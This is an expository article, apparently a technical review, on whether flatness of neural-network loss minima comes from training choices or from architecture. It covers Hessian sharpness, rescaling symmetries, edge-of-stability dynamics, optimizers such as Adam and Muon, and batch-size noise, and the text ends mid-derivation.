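# Where flatness in the loss landscape comes from: training choices or network architecture

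## What flatness means and what could produce it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and the training loss is a single number that measures the remaining error. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a surface, called the loss landscape, over a space with one axis per weight. Training usually ends near a minimum, a point from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss. The landscape there is often surprisingly flat, meaning that in most directions the weights can move some way before the loss rises noticeably. This flatness may come from how networks are trained or from their layered architecture, which makes many weights redundant even before training.

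The basic training method is gradient descent. From random starting weights (the initialization), each step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way: w ← w − η∇L(w). The learning rate η scales the step. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the shape of the ground there depends on second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix of all of them, with a row and a column for each weight. For a small displacement δ from a minimum,

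L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the curvature along it. A step of length t in that direction raises the loss by about ½λt². If λ is zero, the direction is flat, at least until higher-order terms matter.

A Hessian has as many eigenvalues as the network has weights, and they can be summarized in one number in several ways. Here, "sharpness" without a qualifier means the largest eigenvalue, and flatness means low sharpness. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. At a minimum none of them is negative, so the sharpness lies between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace itself. In a network with a million weights, a trace of 100 is compatible with any sharpness from 0.0001 to 100. Away from a minimum, positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace and make a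 saddle look flat, as Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*. Basin volume instead measures the size of the connected region around a solution in which the loss stays below some threshold. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, observes that the field has no agreed definition of flatness.

The choice matters because a solution can be flat in nearly every direction and still very sharp in a few. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, proved a version of this for linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. In a network with m layers, d inputs and d outputs, the loss rises from a minimum along at most d² perpendicular directions. It is flat along the rest, which make up at least a fraction 1 − 1/m of all directions. With ten layers, at least 90 percent of the directions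 are flat, but the loss can rise arbitrarily steeply along the others.

Interest in flatness dates from the 1990s. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and the longer *Flat Minima* (1997), described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one before the network stops working. The network therefore takes fewer bits to describe, which makes it simpler and should make it overfit less. Their algorithm enlarges a box of acceptable weights while it lowers the error. On a small noisy classification task, ten networks trained with it came within 0.25 percentage points of the best achievable error rate, while ten networks with ordinary training missed it by 1.10 to 1.37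 points.

People still care about flatness because flat minima may generalize better, meaning they do better on new data, but this link is disputed. Pouplin and colleagues call it an open problem. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that networks trained with standard safeguards against overfitting often end up at sharper minima than networks trained without them, yet generalize better.

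### A network with two weights

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each. Fix the input at 1. The output is then f = w₂·w₁, and with a target of y = 1 the loss is

L = ½(1 − w₂w₁)².

Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. These points form a hyperbola, which is the level floor of a curved valley. At these points, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, so the other is w₁² + w₂². The zero eigenvalue is the curvature along the valley, and w₁² + w₂² is the curvature straight across it.

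The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function. A step of length 0.1 in the direction of highest curvature raises the loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and by about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), and 0.5 is the loss of a network that outputs zero. Mulayoff and Michaeli solve the same problem for any number of layers (they leave out the factor ½, so their values are double these). They find that the flattest minima are those where all the weights have equal magnitude, which is the simplest case of balanced weights.

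A little algebra splits the sharpness into two parts. Since w₁w₂ = 1,

w₁² + w₂² = 2 + (w₁ − w₂)².

The 2 is the same for every two-weight network that fits this target, regardless of how its weights were found. It is the intrinsic sharpness, the lowest sharpness any solution can have for a given architecture and task. The remainder, (w₁ − w₂)², is the algorithm-chosen sharpness, which depends on where in the valley training ended. It is 0 at (1, 1) and 98.01 at (10, 0.1).

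The general form of this split comes from Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples). They write

T = T_intrinsic + Δ_learning,

where T is the Hessian trace. In the two-weight network the trace and the sharpness coincide, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. In larger networks they do not, and the split needs a stated measure. The use of it is to discipline claims about what an algorithm prefers: an effect that changes only T_intrinsic is no evidence of a preference, since every algorithm that fits the data has to pay that amount.

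Xu and colleagues also warn against inferring a preference for flat or sharp regions from the course of training, and the two-weight network shows why. From (0.1, 0.1), where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 0.99, gradient descent with small steps follows the diagonal to (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2. This is the network's flattest minimum, but someone who watched only the sharpness would see it double and might conclude that gradient descent favors sharp regions.

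### The rescaling objection

The move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is an example of a general rescaling symmetry. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged. This holds for linear layers, and also for layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), because multiplying a ReLU's input by α multiplies its output by α. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to argue against the definitions of flatness then in use.

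Rescaling divides the Hessian's entries for the enlarged layer by α², multiplies those for the shrunken layer by α², and leaves the mixed entries unchanged. With α = 10, the Hessian at (1, 1), whose entries are all 1, becomes one with rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100). So for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, another minimum computes the same function with arbitrarily large sharpness and trace. Ignoring a few steep directions does not help much, because Dinh and colleagues show that in deeper networks a suitable rescaling can inflate many eigenvalues at once.

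Basin volume fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite for every minimum. Around any minimum, one can draw a small box in which the loss stays low. Rescaling moves the box along the valley to a place where the loss is equally low and which does not overlap the old one, and one can repeat this forever. If the two layers have the same number of weights, every copy has the same volume, so the total is infinite. If they have different numbers, the volume of the copies grows without limit as rescaling continues in one direction. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip between two hyperbolas, which narrows as it runs outward but too slowly for its area to be finite. Josz uses the same product of two weights to make this point. Any usable version of basin volume must therefore limit how far out it counts.

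A third measure, the worst rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, does no better. Rescaling can make one layer so small that the point where that layer is zero falls within the fixed distance. At that point, the network's output no longer depends on its input. For example, (10, 0.1) is only 0.1 away from (10, 0).

Raw flatness therefore cannot by itself explain why a network generalizes, since an equally good and much sharper copy always exists. But this argument is about which minima exist and doesn't address which ones training reaches, so it is not really an objection when the question is where flatness comes from. Gradient descent takes its steps in the raw weights, and it can settle only where the raw sharpness is below a threshold that the learning rate sets. The right measure for this question is therefore one that distinguishes (1, 1) from (10, 0.1).

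### Measures that survive rescaling

The objection does need an answer when the question is generalization, and several groups have built measures of flatness in which the size of the weights cancels the effect of α.

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) fixes the worst-rise measure with adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size rather than letting every weight move the same distance. In the two-weight network, a perturbed point is (w₁(1 + u₁), w₂(1 + u₂)), with (u₁, u₂) inside a small circle. The output there is (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) whichever minimum is perturbed, so the worst rise is the same everywhere in the valley.

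Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, repaired the trace. For one chosen layer with weight rows w_s, their relative flatness is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_{s,s′}),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows and H_{s,s′} holds the second derivatives between row s and row s′. (Despite the name, a small κ means a flat minimum.) When rescaling shrinks the weights and inflates the Hessian, the two changes cancel. In the two-weight network κ is w₂²·w₁², which is 1 at every minimum.

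*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the Fisher–Rao norm as a measure of a network's capacity. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives it as θᵀFθ, where θ is the vector of all weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the network's predictions change as the weights change. The norm covers all layers at once, and in ReLU networks, rescaling the weights around a single unit does not change it. For the two-weight network with standard Gaussian noise on the output, F equals the Hessian at a minimum and the norm is (2w₁w₂)² = 4.

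| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Basin volume | infinite | infinite |
| Worst rise within distance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive sharpness, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative flatness (either layer) | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

It is less clear whether these measures restore the link between flatness and generalization. Kwon and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and compared each measure with the generalization gap (the difference between loss on new data and training loss). The rank correlation was 0.636 for adaptive sharpness and 0.174 for ordinary sharpness. Petzka and colleagues compared several measures across 110 minima of a small image classifier. Relative flatness tracked the gap best and the Fisher–Rao norm worst, so invariance alone does not make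 a measure predictive. Their theory also assumes that small changes in the network's internal features do not change the correct label. When they used synthetic data that violated this assumption, the correlation disappeared.

Results from larger and more recent models support the hypothesis less well. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examines several versions of adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization, and in several cases the sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set. Mason-Williams and colleagues included relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm among their measures, so rescaling does not explain their result.

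Invariance also has a drawback, because in the two-weight network these measures completely remove the part of the sharpness that the training algorithm determines. Larger networks have minima that compute different functions, so invariant measures can still vary there, but the raw sharpness or the trace is usually better for studying how training affected the curvature.

### Two explanations

Much of the disagreement turns on which eigenvalues one has in mind, the few large ones or the great mass near zero.

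According to the training explanation, the landscape contains minima of widely different sharpness, and the training procedure selects among them. The two-weight network is a clear example. The same data, architecture and function are compatible with any sharpness from 2 upward, so whether training ends at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) must depend on where it started and how it moved. Plain gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so a learning rate of 0.1 rules out every minimum sharper than 20. The randomness of small batches may push training further toward flat minima, and so may regularizers, which are additions to training that discourage large weights or sharp surroundings. Xu and colleagues describe the belief that SGD drives networks toward flat minima as a long-standing consensus, although they dispute it.

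The architectural explanation attributes most of the flatness to compositional structure. A network is a chain of layers, so its output depends on products of weights. The one-weight model f = w, with the same target, has a single minimum, a sharpness of 1 and no flat direction. Splitting its weight into two creates a valley whatever the optimizer, but also raises the lowest attainable sharpness from 1 to 2, so extra layers don't flatten the landscape in every respect. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) attributes the mass of tiny eigenvalues to symmetries of the weights that are exact in deep linear networks and that ReLUs break only weakly. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) constructs large convex regions of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so.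 In one ReLU network, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along generic ones. The paper reports that such regions emerge and persist during training, which supports redundancy as a source of flatness but not the stronger claim that all of it is in place at the start. The volume hypothesis goes further and holds that solutions that generalize well fill so much of weight space that almost any search would find one.

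## Learning rate and optimizer: which minima training can settle in

The argument that flatness comes from training choices is strongest for the learning rate, because a short calculation gives the sharpness above which gradient descent moves away from a minimum.

### The stability threshold

Take a loss with one weight, L = ½λw², whose minimum is at zero and whose curvature is λ. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

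w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

Each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If ηλ is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight jumps across the minimum at each step and lands closer. If ηλ is above 2, the weight lands farther away each time, and the error grows exponentially. The stability threshold is therefore λ = 2/η.

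On a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so it diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and the weights converge. At 0.11, the threshold is 18.2, so the weights diverge along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one.

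In the two-weight network, a learning rate of 0.1 puts the threshold at 20. Near (1, 1) each step multiplies a small error by 0.8. Near (10, 0.1) the factor is about −9, so the error grows ninefold with every step. The only minima that can hold the weights are those with w₁² + w₂² below 20, which lie between about (0.22, 4.47) and (4.47, 0.22), along with their mirror images with both signs reversed. A learning rate of 0.5 shortens this stretch to the part between (0.52, 1.93) and (1.93, 0.52). Above a learning rate of 1, the threshold drops below the intrinsic sharpness of 2 and no minimum is stable. (Weights that land exactly on a sharp minimum stay there, because the gradient is zero, but the slightest error dislodges them.)

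The quadratic calculation cannot predict where the weights go after they leave the minimum, because the real loss is not quadratic. Suppose training starts at (5, 0.21), right beside a minimum with sharpness 25.04, with a learning rate of 0.1. The output swings above and below the target by growing amounts, and in twelve steps the loss climbs from 0.001 to 8.4. The swings then shrink, and by step 20 the weights have almost settled near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8.

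The algebra shows why. Let e = w₁w₂ − 1 be the error in the output and s = w₁² + w₂², which equals the sharpness on the valley floor. One step changes s by exactly

−4ηe − ηe²(4 − ηs).

While the output alternates around the target, the first term alternates in sign and mostly cancels out. The second term is negative at every step as long as s is below 4/η, so the oscillations push the weights toward the flatter part of the valley. Above 4/η the second term becomes positive, and weights that start at (10, 0.11) diverge.

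The final sharpness of 12.8 is well below the threshold of 2/η = 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that this gap is common in matrix factorization and two-layer networks, whereas deep networks tend to finish just below the threshold. This happens because the sharpness of deep networks keeps rising as they fit the data (progressive sharpening) until it reaches the threshold.

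### How training proceeds at the edge

Cohen and colleagues followed this process in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on all the data. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200, and the weights then began to swing along the steepest direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For about 215 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss, and then the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over long ones.

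A second experiment shows that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. After 6,000 steps with a threshold of 200, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate, raising the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training survives. They track the displacement x of the weights along the steepest direction, and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step gives

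x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary downhill motion raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. At first x is tiny, and y rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the change in y given by the second equation becomes negative, so the sharpness falls. Eventually y becomes negative, x shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

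The x² term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic. Its effect resembles that of a ball bouncing between the walls of a valley that narrows in one direction along its floor. The ball sits higher, on average, where the valley is narrow, so the average slope pushes it toward the wide part, where the valley is flatter. The e² term in the two-weight network works the same way, but that network has no progressive sharpening to push the weights back toward the threshold.

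The loss still falls because the swings are confined to one direction, while the weights keep moving downhill in the others. A swing of size x adds roughly x²/η to the loss, where η is the learning rate, and this amount stays bounded. Damian and colleagues show that, apart from the swings, the weights stay close to the path they would follow if training minimized the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. This is the best theoretical support for the view that the learning rate regularizes sharpness.

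Their analysis assumes progressive sharpening instead of deriving it, and it allows only one eigenvalue to cross the threshold. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the next few eigenvalues also rose and leveled off near 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness.

### What happens when only the learning rate changes

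If the learning rate η sets the sharpness, changing only η should change the sharpness in line with 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found this in eleven network designs on the 5,000 images, with two loss functions, and also in a small transformer trained on text and in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. The one regular exception is that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness drops late in training because the curvature of this loss becomes small once the network's predictions are confident.

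In a VGG network, a deep image classifier, sharpness rose from 6.3 at initialization to a peak of 2,227.6 when the researchers approximated training with infinitely small steps. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. A learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, trained the network in 329 steps. Depending on the step size, the same network on the same data can therefore pass through regions whose sharpness differs by a factor of almost 180. Training with the smaller learning rate is too slow to be practical, so practical full-batch training of such a network reaches the threshold.

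Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, measured how the learning rate affects sharpness at the end of training. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with two layers of 200 ReLUs on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Every run started from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss. The final sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate until the rate passed a critical value, which is 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach. Above that value, the final sharpness closely followed 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The pattern also held for convolutional networks, a residual network and a vision transformer, and for different activation functions and stopping points.

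Below the critical learning rate, the norm of the weights (a measure of their overall size) was nearly constant, but above it the norm tended to grow as the sharpness fell. This held for three different norms.

### Is flatter simpler?

The growing norm is a problem for the idea that flat minima are simple. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, but theorists also widely use a small norm as a sign of simplicity. In the two-weight network the two criteria agree, because w₁² + w₂² is both the sharpness and the squared norm. Matveev and colleagues' experiments show that this agreement does not hold in larger networks.

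They explain the conflict with a small model whose output is Σ wᵢ²xᵢ, trained on a single example with positive inputs xᵢ and target y. If the model fits the example using only input i, its squared norm is wᵢ² = y/xᵢ and its sharpness is 4xᵢy, so using a larger input gives a smaller norm but higher sharpness. With inputs 1 and 4 and a target of 4, using the larger input gives a squared norm of 1 and a sharpness of 64, while using the smaller one gives 4 and 16. The first is the smallest-norm solution for this example and the second is the flattest, and they compute different functions.

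This suggests that a high learning rate does more than rescale the weights toward balance, since that alone would make the norm smaller. Matveev and colleagues also find the trade-off when they replace sharpness with measures that rescaling doesn't change.

Neither criterion reliably predicts performance on new data. In these experiments, the lowest-norm solutions never had the lowest test error. On MNIST with squared loss, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose again at higher ones. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. Flatter networks are simpler only under some definitions of simplicity, since a high learning rate can make a network flatter but, by a common standard, more complex.

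### Momentum and preconditioners

Few people train with plain gradient descent. Most optimizers add momentum, which means that each step also carries over a fraction β of the previous one. For the heavy-ball version on a quadratic, the error follows

eₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)eₜ − βeₜ₋₁.

The threshold is the curvature at which the error flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Setting eₜ₊₁ = −eₜ = eₜ₋₁ gives ηλ = 2 + 2β. Momentum raises the threshold because steps in alternating directions partly cancel. Nesterov momentum, a variant that evaluates the gradient one momentum step ahead, lowers it instead.

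| Method | Threshold | At β = 0.9 | With η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 2/η | 20 |
| Heavy ball | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η | 38 |
| Nesterov | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 1.36/η | 13.6 |
| Heavy ball, averaged form | (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η) | 38/η | 380 |

The averaged form multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, which is equivalent to scaling the learning rate in heavy ball by the same factor. The same learning rate can therefore give the two forms very different ceilings on sharpness. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness under heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum rose to these ceilings and stayed there.

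Adam, the most common optimizer for large networks, combines the averaged form with a preconditioner P, a diagonal matrix whose entries track the typical size of each weight's recent gradients. Adam divides each weight's step by its entry, so weights with large gradients take relatively smaller steps. The threshold then applies to the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), called the preconditioned sharpness.

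Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch Adam and found that the preconditioned sharpness leveled off at 38/η when β was 0.9, as the formula predicts. They found similar behavior for seven related optimizers. But the raw sharpness usually kept rising. When they kept the preconditioner fixed throughout training, a variant they called "frozen Adam", the raw sharpness mostly stopped growing at the edge of stability. In ordinary Adam, the preconditioner adjusts to the larger gradients in sharp regions, which lets the weights move further into them.

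In the two-weight network, the gradients of w₁ and w₂ are proportional to w₂ and w₁. If P is proportional to the size of the current gradient, the preconditioned sharpness for a given error is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 10.1 at (10, 0.1). The second minimum is about fifty times as sharp as the first, but Adam would need a learning rate only about five times smaller to stay in it.

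These results partly support the training explanation, because the choice of optimizer changes how sharp a solution can be. But they also weaken the claim that training favors flatness. Cohen and colleagues conclude that full-batch Adam reaches sharper solutions than full-batch gradient descent, and they cite an earlier experiment in which a VGG network ended up 40 times as sharp with an adaptive optimizer as with SGD. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam's ability to reach sharper solutions may be why it is so forgiving to use.

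The thresholds are also less exact than the early experiments suggested. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers, at five learning rates each, and divided the observed sharpness by the predicted threshold. Heavy ball and Adam stayed close to the prediction, with median ratios of 0.95 and 0.96. For plain gradient descent, the ratio increased with the learning rate, from 0.90 to 1.62. For AdaGrad, whose preconditioner accumulates all past gradients, it reached 21. Lee and Lee attribute the excess to the threshold's assumption that the optimizer moves along the direction of highest curvature, since the actual steps often point elsewhere. When they used the curvature along the step instead, most of the differences between optimizers disappeared.

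### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer that is increasingly popular for training language models, makes the choice of measure even more important. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1, so that the step is equally strong in every direction the gradient contains. Unlike Adam's preconditioner, Muon's mixes weights within a layer.

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, 2026) worked out this preconditioner and measured the preconditioned sharpness in a small network on CIFAR-10. This sharpness rose well above the threshold for heavy-ball momentum, but training remained stable. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, 2026) studied the core of Muon without momentum and used a different measure of sharpness, the highest curvature over steps of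 length 1, with length measured in the optimizer's own norm (the largest singular value of any layer's step). This generalized sharpness settled at or slightly above 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness remained far below that value. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, 2026) also saw the generalized sharpness level off in language models, although successive steps did not simply reverse each other as they do in the one-weight case.

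So Muon probably does have an edge of stability, but ordinary sharpness is the wrong measure for finding it. The theory is also weaker than for plain gradient descent. Below 2/η, Islamov and colleagues prove that such methods converge on a quadratic from any starting point. Above 2/η, they prove divergence only for starting points on one particular line, whereas plain gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) also stresses this limitation.

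### Which optimizer ends up flattest

Čović and colleagues also compared the sharpness of networks after ordinary small-batch training. They tuned each optimizer separately on CIFAR-10 and trained a small convolutional network 64 times with each, under both a fixed learning rate and one that fell linearly. The table gives the averages, with adaptive sharpness in hundredths.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Training accuracy | Raw sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
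|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, normalized weights | fixed | 97% | 69 | 0.82 |
| Muon, weight decay | fixed | 98% | 58 | 0.96 |
| SGD | fixed | 87% | 62 | 2.06 |
| Adam | fixed | 91% | 134 | 1.93 |
| Muon, normalized weights | falling | 100% | 45 | 0.71 |
| Muon, weight decay | falling | 100% | 13 | 0.70 |
| SGD | falling | 98% | 3 | 0.32 |
| Adam | falling | 99% | 105 | 0.56 |

Adam had the highest raw sharpness under both schedules, as expected from its preconditioner. The ranking by adaptive sharpness changed with the schedule. Muon was the flattest at a fixed learning rate and the sharpest with a falling one, because its values changed little while those of SGD and Adam dropped a lot. This may be partly because SGD and Adam had not finished fitting the data at a fixed rate, as their training accuracy shows.

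A simple threshold account does not easily explain the effect of the schedule. A falling learning rate raises the threshold and so allows sharper minima, but raw sharpness fell for every optimizer, from 62 to 3 for SGD. One plausible explanation is the late drop in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues saw with cross-entropy, since the runs with a falling rate fit the data more completely. In any case, the threshold at the end of training cannot have set these values. Flatness was also linked to generalization only at a fixed learning rate, where runs with lower adaptive sharpness had smaller generalization gaps within each optimizer (correlations of 0.45 to 0.69).

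In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) compared two optimizers, SGD with momentum and AdamW (a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step). They fine-tuned 84 copies of a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10 and measured the relative flatness of the final layer. SGD's solutions were flatter than AdamW's at every learning rate they tried, and its generalization gap was smaller. Raising the learning rate made the SGD solutions flatter but the AdamW solutions sharper. This fits the idea that the optimizer matters as much as the learning rate, but it is limited evidence about whole networks because the study measured only one layer and started every run from the same pretrained backbone.

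### A ceiling on sharpness

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the solution a network learns depends on the optimizer. The architecture determines which functions the network can represent, but training reaches only some of them, and the optimizer affects which ones. They therefore want researchers to design optimizers for the kind of solution that results as well as for speed. Their examples are about forgetting and sparsity. In one, small networks with identical starting weights learned three versions of a digit task in sequence. Those trained with Shampoo, an optimizer whose preconditioner accounts for interactions between weights, forgot less and used fewer dimensions to represent their inputs than those trained with SGD or AdamW. This is good evidence that the choice of optimizer affects which solution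 training reaches, although it does not concern sharpness.

Pascanu and colleagues concede that changing how the network is parameterized can often replace a change of optimizer. With very small steps, the output f of the two-weight network changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(1 − f), whereas the output of the one-weight model f = w changes at the rate 1 − f. Splitting the weight in two therefore has the same effect on the output as giving the one-weight model a learning rate that varies during training. This matters for the dispute about flatness because whether an effect counts as architecture or optimizer depends partly on how the model is described.

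A more direct objection to the training explanation is that a stability threshold rules out sharp minima but doesn't explain why flat ones exist. The two-weight network has no stable minimum at learning rates above 1, and raising the learning rate further cannot create one. In experiments by Matveev and colleagues, learning rates below the critical value had almost no effect on the final sharpness, which must then depend on the network, the data and the starting weights. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) similarly finds that sharpness rises during training only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize.

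The VGG network is the best example for both the training and the architecture explanations. Its sharpness was 6.3 before training, already below the ceiling of 12.5 that the high learning rate imposed. The learning rate kept sharpness from rising into the thousands, but it did not produce the initial flatness.

The reply is weaker for the largest eigenvalue than it first appears. Where progressive sharpening drives a network up to the ceiling, the ceiling largely determines the sharpness, and the learning rate predicts it across very different architectures, usually to within a factor of two for plain gradient descent. The reply is much stronger for all the other eigenvalues. A network with a million weights and a million eigenvalues of 19 would have no flat directions, but it would still be stable at a learning rate of 0.1.

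## Batch size and gradient noise

The thresholds above assume that every step uses all the training data. In practice, each step uses a small batch of B examples, so its gradient differs from the full gradient by a random error called gradient noise, whose variance falls roughly as 1/B. If this noise steers training toward flat minima, as many researchers believe, it could also answer the objection that the learning rate restrains only the few largest eigenvalues.

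### The large-batch experiments

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) popularized this idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They compared networks trained on the usual small batches, about 32 to 512 examples, with networks trained on larger ones. The large-batch networks did worse on new data and tended to end at sharp minima, while the small-batch networks consistently ended at flat ones. Small-batch training also moved the weights 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point, according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021). Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference in flatness to gradient noise.

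But a larger batch also means fewer steps in each epoch (one pass through the data), and a learning rate chosen for small batches may not suit it. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. They therefore increased the number of epochs in proportion to the batch size, training 16 times as long for a batch 16 times as large. This removed the gap in test performance, but it also removed the time saved by using large batches. The review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) reports that adjusting the learning rate and adding batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using batch statistics, also closed much of the gap.

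These corrections refute the claim that large batches inevitably generalize worse, but they don't show that noise is irrelevant. One reason is that they concern test performance, not sharpness. Another is that in several theories, the effect of noise grows with η/B, where η is the learning rate, and builds up over many steps. Under those theories, a higher learning rate and longer training would restore much of the noise effect that the larger batch had removed.

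### Escape from sharp basins

One theory treats gradient noise like heat. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in weight space. After a long time, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/τ), where the temperature τ is proportional to η/B. For a minimum with d weights and Hessian H, the probability of being in its basin is then proportional to

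τ^(d/2) · (det H)^(−1/2).

The determinant is the product of the curvatures. If two one-dimensional basins are equally deep and have curvatures of 1 and 100, the weights spend ten times as long in the flatter one.

The temperature cancels out when the two basins are compared, so the batch size affects how soon this preference appears but not how strong it is. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) similarly proves that SGD tends toward flatter minima regardless of batch size, but may take exponentially long to reach them. A larger η/B speeds this up, although the resulting network may generalize worse.

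The waiting time is a serious problem for this theory. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) cites a result that jumping between basins generally takes at least on the order of exp(1/η) steps, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 10⁴³ steps, ignoring constants that depend on the barrier's height. The theory's formula also assumes isolated minima. In the two-weight network, one curvature is zero everywhere along the valley, so the determinant is zero and the formula does not apply.

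### Stability under noise

Noise also changes which minima are stable. Take a network with one output and squared loss that fits every training example exactly, and let gᵢ be the gradient of its output on example i. The Hessian H is then the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, and its trace T is the average squared length of gᵢ. If a small displacement δ moves the weights away from the minimum, a step on example i alone gives

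δ ← δ − η(gᵢᵀδ)gᵢ.

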